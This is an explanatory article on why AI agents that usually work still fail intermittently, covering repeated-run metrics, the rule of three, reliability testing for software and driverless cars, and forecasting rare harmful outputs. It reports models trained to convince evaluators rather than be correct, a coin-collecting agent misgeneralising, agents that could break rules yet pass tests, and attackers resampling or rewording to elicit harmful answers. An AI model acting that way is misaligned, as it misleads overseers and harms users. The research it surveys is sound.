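# Why AI systems that usually work still fail: intended and actual performance in deployment

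## Intended performance, actual performance and intermittent failure

The intended performance of an AI system is what its developer or user wants it to do, whether or not anyone wrote that down. Its actual performance is what it does when people use it. In a system good enough to release, the two usually match. When they don't, the failure is often intermittent, meaning that it appears on some occasions but not on others that look the same to the user. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fail in this way. So do agents, which are language models that use software tools over many steps, for instance to search files, run commands and edit code.

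*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) records a clear case of intermittent failure. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download. Its task was to add a method to Paginator, a class that splits long lists into pages in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The agent attempted the task several times, with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. In two of these runs, the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its working notes were the same. In one run it then planned to search for the Paginator class, and in the other it planned to check the Django source code. In the first run, it searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and put the method in the right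 place.

### How a model picks words and an agent takes steps

A language model writes one token at a time. It uses all the text so far to score every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. A token's probability is proportional to exp(score ÷ temperature), so if there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token. This should make every run identical, but small differences in the servers' arithmetic can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, so two runs can match for 93 tokens and differ at the 94th.

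An agent runs this process in a loop. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes an agent that starts from an instruction. At each step, it generates some reasoning and an action, receives an observation (such as the output of a command or the contents of a file), and adds the action and observation to its history. It generates the next action from that whole history. A finished run scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. Because each action depends on the history, a small early difference can grow. In the Django case, a different sentence in the notes led to a different search command, which returned different text, and the rest of the run built on that text.

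Token 94 should not be treated as the whole explanation, though, because runs of the same agent usually diverge early, even when they end the same way. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, measuring how closely each kept to the tools that most successful runs use. It found no detectable difference up to the halfway point. So an early change of wording may make two runs diverge without yet determining which of them will fail.

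### From what people want to what the system does

A result can miss the intention behind it for reasons other than randomness in word choice. Things can go wrong when somebody decides what they want, when somebody specifies it, when developers train a model and build software around it, and when people use the product.

The intended performance may be vague, and the developer and user may have different intentions. Anthropic warns in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) that two engineers can read the same initial specification and reach different conclusions about how the system should handle unusual cases.

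A specification captures only part of what people want. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a standard set of test tasks for agents. A task can ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the automatic check looks in one particular place, so an agent can follow its instructions and still fail. In a test about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and a better solution for the customer than the test allowed for, which counted as a failure. Tests can also pass agents that should fail. In *τ-bench*, a test by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), an agent serves retail and airline customers played by a second language model. Each run is scored mainly by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. The researchers acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's rules by processing a return without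 the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass.

Training adds further problems, because developers specify much of what they want from a model through feedback and examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two. In goal misspecification, the goal that people give a system is an imperfect stand-in for the one they have in mind. In one experiment, feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old spot.

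Finally, conditions in use differ from those in development. Customers phrase requests in unforeseen ways, tools time out, and computers run short of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. Sampling also introduces chance at this stage. Mistakes from the earlier steps can also look like bad luck in use, because they may stay hidden until a particular input exposes them. For example, the agent that had learned to go to a place was indistinguishable from one that had learned to collect coins as long as the coin stayed in the same place.

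### Reliability, capability and safety

Bengio and colleagues define a system as reliable to the degree that it does what its developer or user intends. For a system in daily use, this has to mean doing so repeatedly, in the conditions in which people use it. Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, so a single success can show that a system is capable without showing that it is reliable.

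Lee uses repeated runs to distinguish failures of reliability from failures of capability. The data cover 22 models (the best of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, since superseded) on 108 tasks that require software tools, with three runs for each pairing of model and task. The model succeeded every time in 12.5% of the pairings, failed every time in 65.0%, and had mixed results in 22.5%. Lee treats failures in the mixed group as failures of reliability, since the same model had shown that it could do the task. However, three runs are too few to identify every intermittent failure. A model with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed in all three runs 73% of the time (0.9³), so it will usually be counted as always succeeding. A model with a 10% chance will usually fail all three and appear incapable. The true share of pairings with intermittent results is therefore probably higher than 22.5%.

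In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and limits on how much harm a failure does. They try to measure all of these independently of how often the agent succeeds. They caution that an agent could do well on such measures "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent". Bengio and colleagues' definition, which is based on intention, would class that agent as unreliable, however steady its behaviour. Their definition suits the present question better, because a system that consistently does the wrong thing is still failing. The narrower measures remain useful for finding out how a system falls short.

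Safety is separate from reliability. A system can do exactly what its user intends when the user intends harm. It can also work correctly 999 times in a thousand and erase a hospital's records the other time. A program that recommends the wrong film half the time is unreliable but harmless. Much depends on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but still, as Rabanser and colleagues put it, "an unacceptable autonomous system".

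### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults, terms that people often use interchangeably. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and an error can disappear before it affects anyone, for instance when the program overwrites it.

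In the Django case, the misplaced method was an error while the agent could still move it, and the failure came when the run ended with the method in the wrong place. The old vocabulary describes failures in learned systems well, but it fits faults rather loosely because they are harder to identify. In an ordinary program, the fault might be a line of code that a programmer can find and correct. Here it is presumably some property of the trained model, spread across billions of numbers, that makes a narrow search one likely continuation among several.

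This definition has two further advantages. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for, so the definition covers the gaps between what people want and what they specify. They also grade failures by their consequences. A minor failure does about as much harm as correct service does good, while a catastrophic one does orders of magnitude more.

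The most useful part of their scheme for understanding intermittent failure is the distinction between solid faults, which can be activated at will, and elusive faults, which cannot be reproduced systematically. They observe that most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive, because activation depends on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, had offered an explanation for this two decades earlier. Gray worked with systems from Tandem Computers, which built machines designed to keep running when parts failed. Design reviews, testing and months of use remove most of the bugs that cause a failure every time, which Gray called Bohrbugs, after the solid Bohr atom. The bugs that remain are mostly Heisenbugs, which disappear when a programmer looks for them, sometimes because looking changes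 the conditions that trigger them. To measure this, Gray examined error logs from several dozen systems for one program, the spooler, in which a second process retried any operation that the first had failed to complete. Of 132 software faults, only one recurred on the retry.

That is a single program on one company's machines, and Gray offered the general claim as a conjecture. Still, the reasoning applies to AI systems too. As developers remove the failures they can reproduce, intermittent failures make up a growing share of those that remain. Tandem's processes checked their own data and stopped at the first sign of trouble, which signaled the backup to take over. This remedy is harder to apply to a language model, because a wrong answer can look just like a right one, and then nothing triggers a second try.

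### Random failures and hidden systematic ones

Two kinds of failure can look intermittent to a user. Some failures are random, so the same input under the same conditions sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Others are systematic and recur whenever the same input or condition recurs, but the user cannot tell which inputs will fail.

Suppose a customer service agent always handles "cancel my subscription" correctly and always mishandles "end my plan" (both phrases are from Rabanser and colleagues). A manager who reads the complaints sees an agent that handles cancellations well on most days and badly on others. Yet each failure would happen again if someone replayed the customer's exact words. The hidden condition that triggers a failure could also be a date format in the database or an unusually long order history.

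Developers can tell random failures from systematic ones by repeating the identical input several times. The distinction matters because retrying often fixes a random failure, while a systematic failure recurs until somebody changes the input or the system. Many real cases will fall in between. For example, an odd phrasing might raise the chance of failure from 1% to 60%, which would make the failure partly systematic and partly random.

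### pass@k and pass^k

An average success rate cannot reveal which kind of failure a system has. Two measures based on repeated runs can. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. It suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out a good solution from several attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced the second, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that all k runs succeed. They had customer service in mind, where many people bring the same request and each of them needs the right result. If a system succeeds on a given task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then for that task

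pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k,

and the score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

Take two systems that each score 90%. One always fails the same tenth of the tasks. The other fails any task one time in ten, at random. Over eight runs they look like this:

| System | One run | All eight succeed (pass^8) | At least one of eight succeeds (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same tenth of tasks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
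| Fails any task one time in ten | 0.90 | 0.43 | nearly 1 |

For the first system, p is 1 on nine tenths of the tasks and 0 on the rest, so its pass^8 is also 0.90. For the second, p is 0.9 on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, and the chance of eight failures in a row on a given task is one in a hundred million. Any system that averages 90% on single runs has a pass^8 between 0.43 and 0.90 if the runs are independent. A higher value in that range indicates that failures depend more on the task and less on chance.

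Quick calculations can easily miss the difference between an agent that sometimes fails on every task and one that always fails on some tasks. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, so its chance of passing all three of three runs is 0.75³, or about 42%. This is correct if the 75% rate holds for each task. If the agent always solves the same three quarters of the tasks and never solves the others, the figure stays at 75%.

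Testers don't know p, so they estimate it from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and nine of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 9/45, or 0.20. This is well below 0.43, the true value for a task with a 90% success rate, but such a task will also quite often succeed in all ten runs and get an estimate of 1. Over many tasks, the estimates average out to the correct value. Real agents tend to fall between purely random and purely systematic failure. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs and had a pass^8 of about 25%, where purely random failure would have given 2% and purely systematic failure 61%.

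## What probability theory says about rare failures

An agent that completes 1,000 runs without a failure may never fail, or it may fail once in every 2,000 runs on average. At that rate, it would still complete 1,000 runs without a failure about 61% of the time. A clean record can therefore only put an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of runs.

### The rule of three

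If every run fails with probability f, independently of the others, the chance that N runs all succeed is (1 − f)^N. This is pass^k again, with N runs instead of k. The upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would be too unlikely to believe. Testers usually set that point at 5%:

(1 − f)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so

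f ≈ 3/N.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when many surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a particular complication cannot rule out a risk of one in 20.

The 95% confidence attached to this limit means that a system with a failure rate above 3/N would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. It does not mean that the true failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/N.

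Each extra factor of a thousand in reliability multiplies the cost of demonstrating it by a thousand:

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Clean runs needed | Time at one run a minute | Time with 1,000 copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | about 3,000 | 50 hours | 3 minutes |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 5.7 years | 50 hours |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 5,700 years | 5.7 years |

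A single failure in the first of these tests raises the number of runs required from about 3,000 to about 4,700. A system that only just meets its target will probably fail at least once in 3,000 runs. A system with half the target failure rate has a 22% chance of completing them without a failure, and one with a tenth of the target rate has a 74% chance. So a developer who wants to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a thousand needs a system whose actual rate is closer to one in ten thousand.

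Developers can run many copies of a language model at once, so they can collect trials faster than they could with test flights. But they still have to check whether each answer is right. At a minute per answer, one person working full time would need nearly 30 years to check 3 million. An automatic checker is faster, but if it wrongly flags one answer in 100,000 and the model fails once in a million, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real failure.

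The runs also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same task often aren't. Suppose a developer runs 300 tasks ten times each and sees no failures. If failures are random and equally likely on every task, these count as 3,000 independent runs and the limit is 0.1%. If each task either always fails or always succeeds, the repeats add no information and the limit is 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines related cases for driverless cars and finds that failures increase the testing needed, and that consecutive failures increase it further.

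### Why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy under test would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

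Butler and Finelli also considered a shortcut, which was to plot how the failure rate falls with each bug fix and extend the line. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They calculated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

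The paper describes an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years instead of 1.1 million. This doesn't help with flight computers, which handle ten or more inputs a second. It might help with an AI system that people consult only occasionally, if its answers can also be checked quickly.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how confident an observer with no prior opinion about a program should be after seeing it run without failing. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of doing so for another 1,000. Testers would need to see a billion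 failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence could fill the gap left by testing. If a development method has produced n products, all satisfactory, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being satisfactory, which is only 92% after ten successes. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Separately written programs that check one another tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Combining all the evidence justifies more confidence than testing alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

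### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

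The calculation assumes that every mile is equally risky and independent of the others, and that the cars don't change during the test. It also uses a fixed human death rate as the benchmark, although that rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. The 2013 figure includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. Excluding them would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test.

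The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died, so that figure is a minimum. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. For a 5% improvement, the distance is 215 billion miles.

Their conclusion applies to evidence gathered before release. After release, a large commercial fleet can cover hundreds of millions of miles, but passengers and other road users bear the risk while the evidence is being collected.

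### Ways to manage with less testing

Counting events more common than deaths can shorten the test. By Kalra and Paddock's method, driverless cars would need to travel 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that they match the human injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show that they match the human crash rate. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, proposed counting crashes, since seat belts and airbags will continue to prevent many crashes from becoming fatal. He put the distance at about a million miles, or a year's driving for 100 cars. This works only if driverless cars' crashes are about as deadly as human drivers' crashes. A car that avoided nearly all minor bumps but occasionally failed to detect a lorry while travelling at full speed would have a low crash rate but a high death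 rate.

Another way is to use what engineers already know about the car. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) start with a safety goal and how confident an assessor is, before road testing, that the car meets it. They then make the most pessimistic assumption consistent with that confidence. In practice, they assume that a car that misses the goal is only slightly worse than a human driver, a difference that is hard to detect.

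Suppose the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets it needs to be 95% confident. A road test must then raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, roughly doubling them, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the test must multiply the odds by 171. That takes 476 million miles without a death, more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

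Even the confident assessor saves only a factor of four, which fits Littlewood and Strigini's doubts. The saving also depends on a good reason for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest a separate safety system that can stop the car without machine learning and that engineers can check by conventional methods. A language model giving medical advice has no obvious equivalent except declining to answer.

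Evidence of this sort usually goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a calculation like Zhao and colleagues' and concludes that it could make the necessary testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler propose starting earlier, by designing systems with few enough interacting parts for engineers to analyse their reliability. This is possible for the software around a neural network but difficult for the network itself.

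Simulated miles are much cheaper than real ones. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the driverless-car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on the road and more than 10 billion in simulation. If simulated miles counted in full, Waymo would have passed 275 million miles many times over. But a simulator contains only the hazards its builders put into it, and cars may behave differently in simulation than on the road. Zhao and colleagues therefore use clean simulated driving to raise the assessor's initial confidence, and do not add it to the road mileage.

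Some statisticians object to relying on upper limits at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends using all the available information, including what people knew before the test. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that pessimism builds up when people combine several limits. If a system has ten parts, each with 3,000 clean runs, adding up their limits of 0.1% gives 1% for the whole system. But if every part really failed in 0.1% of runs, the chance of ten clean records would be about one in ten trillion.

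### Why test inputs have to resemble those in use

A system's failure rate is an average over different kinds of input, weighted by how often each occurs, so it can change when the mix of inputs changes, even if the system stays the same. For example, the phrase "end my plan", which the customer service agent always mishandles, might appear in one in 10,000 test requests but in one in 100 real ones. There is about a 74% chance that a test of 3,000 requests would not include the phrase. If nothing else went wrong in that test, the developer would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.1%, but in use the agent would fail on at least 1% of requests.

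The rule of three applies only to the population the testers sampled. If developers choose test tasks by hand, the tasks aren't a random sample of users' requests, so passing them all puts no statistical limit on how often the system will fail in use. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

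A new version of the software raises the same problem. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles it would need to be tested for after the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than twice the original distance. The last figure is so high partly because the method assumes that the assessor has no direct evidence that the new version meets the safety goal and believes only that it is probably no worse than the old one.

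### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A test with no failures can still show how close each query came to producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get safe answers in a test, although one has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a bad answer and the other has a one-in-50 chance. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the aim is to predict how high these probabilities will be in a much larger set of queries.

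The method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest or smallest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They assume that the upper end of the distribution has a shape called a Gumbel tail. If it does, the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, and the researchers can extend that line beyond the number of queries in the test.

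For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. The method predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹. A developer could make this forecast from the first 1,000 queries, even if the model had answered all of them safely.

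Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on model-written requests for dangerous information, using Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did worse and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

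These results depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the later ones, which Jones and colleagues ensured by drawing both from one pool. They also fitted each line to only ten points, so chance can greatly affect the forecasts. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones spans six. Most of the misuse forecasts concerned the probability of one exact text because this is quick to compute, but a model could give the same dangerous information in many other words.

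Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) addressed that last weakness in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sampled answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many samples. Their estimates for some queries also predicted the highest risk among a separate, held-out set of queries. Parulekar and Liu (2026) write in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that such methods remain fragile for even rarer failures, and can be biased or wrongly return an estimate of zero.

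### Large numbers of users and hostile ones

A failure with a chance of one in a thousand per try has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand independent tries, since 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63. After 3,000 tries the chance is 95%. This is the rule of three in reverse: the number of clean runs needed to rule out a failure rate is also the number after which such a failure would very probably have appeared. (The same sum applies to the steps of a long task, if each step can fail independently.)

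Scale can therefore make a rare failure routine. If a model fails once in a million queries on average and answers a million queries a day, it will average one failure a day and fail at least once on 63% of days. At a billion queries a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. A developer who has seen 3 million test runs without a failure still cannot rule out this failure rate. Conventional software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Across 5,000 machines, each of those faults would cause about one error a year.

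If a systematic failure affects a fixed thousandth of all requests, there is the same 63% chance that at least one of a thousand users with different requests encounters it, but repeating a request does not change whether it fails.

Angell and colleagues found that harmful answers often have a random element. They gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests. At temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

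An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes matter when there are 10,000 answers per request. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the model never misbehaved. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, unless its error rate varies between models. Its mistakes still make the exact percentages uncertain.

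A hostile user may need only one harmful answer, so the relevant measure is pass@k, with a harmful answer counted as a success. The user can also choose the inputs. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to get around a model's safeguards, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If rewording raises that chance from one in a thousand to one in ten, the user needs about 30 tries, instead of about 3,000, for a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

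A failure rate measured on ordinary users' requests therefore sets no limit on how often a determined attacker will succeed. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers, so their forecasts don't cover this case either. They suggest that developers also track the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use and revise their forecasts as people's queries change.

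## Experiments that run the same task many times

Running each task five times can reveal whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time, but five runs are far too few to prove that failures are rare. Two studies from 2026 used repeated runs this way. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released over about two years and found that agents had become much more accurate but only a little more reliable. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues changed one condition at a time to find out why an agent may complete a task once and fail at it the next time.

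### How Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and their release dates ranged from March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) to May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each worked as an agent on two tests, GAIA and the airline part of the customer service test τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions, each with one short correct answer that may take web searches, calculations and reading attached files to find. People typically get more than 90% right.

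Every agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer, do not have that setting, so they ran at their defaults. Runs at temperature zero still differ because the servers' arithmetic can vary and, on GAIA, web pages can change.

The researchers then ran the tasks again with reworded instructions, with failing tools and with data in unfamiliar formats. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. From all this they calculated twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better:

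| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether runs take similar time, money and numbers of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, divided by normal accuracy |
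| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool names, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Rewording | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher when the agent succeeds than when it fails |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
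| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average. They publish the scores on a dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

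### How the outcome-consistency score works

If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Its score for a whole test is the average over the tasks. With five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The formula is symmetrical, so two successes also score 0.04, one scores 0.36 and none scores 1.

An agent that always fails therefore gets full marks. Rabanser and colleagues chose this deliberately, because accuracy already measures how often an agent fails and they wanted a separate measure of how much its results vary. If a company knows which tasks an agent always fails, it can give those tasks to a person, which it can't do when the failures are random.

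Five runs of each task give only a rough measure of consistency. An agent whose every run was a coin toss should score 0, but it would average 0.2, because some tasks would by luck have the same result in four or five runs.

The formula in an earlier version of the paper gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as one with three. The researchers corrected the mistake after several readers noticed it, so older figures are not comparable with current ones. *New Paper*, an article by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the earlier version, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The corrected averages over the two tests run from 0.55 to 0.87.

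This metric is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. For a given accuracy A, the lowest possible consistency score is (2A − 1)², which an agent gets when it has the same chance of success on every task. An agent that is right half the time can therefore score anything from 0 to 1, while one that is right 90% or 10% of the time must score at least 0.64.

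Equal outcome consistency scores can be misleading because an agent's accuracy limits how low its score can be. On the tracker's GAIA page, Claude 3 Haiku and the agent with the highest overall reliability both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, but their accuracies are 12.9% and 68.5%. At those accuracies, Haiku could not have scored below 0.55 for consistency, while the other agent could have scored as low as 0.14.

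### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

These are the tracker's averages over both tests for six of the 15 models:

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
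| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Between the oldest and newest of these models, accuracy rose from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.85. These gains are hard to compare because reliability started much higher and so had less room to improve. It may be fairer to compare how far each score fell short of perfect. That shortfall shrank by about three quarters for accuracy and about half for reliability, so reliability still lagged, but by less than in the raw scores.

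Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier with τ-bench's fixed set of tools than on the open web. They acknowledge that the difficulty of the tests or the way they ran them could also explain the difference.

How much reliability has improved depends on how it is defined. The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is approximately (C − 1 + 4A)/4, where A is accuracy and C is outcome consistency. On GAIA, this chance rose from about 40% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to about 75% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, released 13 months later. Someone who needs the right answer every time would notice that improvement.

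Gemini 3.5 Flash's gain in outcome consistency over Gemini 2.5 Flash on GAIA came almost entirely from higher accuracy. The older model's consistency was 73% of the way from the lowest score its accuracy allowed to the highest, and the newer model's was 76% of the way. The newer model solves many more questions, but its results are nearly as erratic as the older model's once accuracy is taken into account.

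Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency was 0.80, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.5. Some of that gap arises because Haiku fails often, and repeated failure counts as consistent. But on GAIA, GPT-5.5 also scores lower within the range its accuracy allows, at 57% of the way up compared with 64% for Haiku. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways.

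The records of agents' actions are compatible with this explanation. Agents tended to use the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.79 for the types of action and 0.63 for their order. Resource use also varied. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for resources on GAIA, which corresponds to a typical spread between runs of about half the average cost, time or number of calls.

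Rabanser and colleagues found that as GAIA's questions got harder, agents' consistency usually rose or fell steadily, depending on the model. They had expected consistency to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, since agents should nearly always pass easy tasks and nearly always fail hard ones.

### Whether agents know when they have failed

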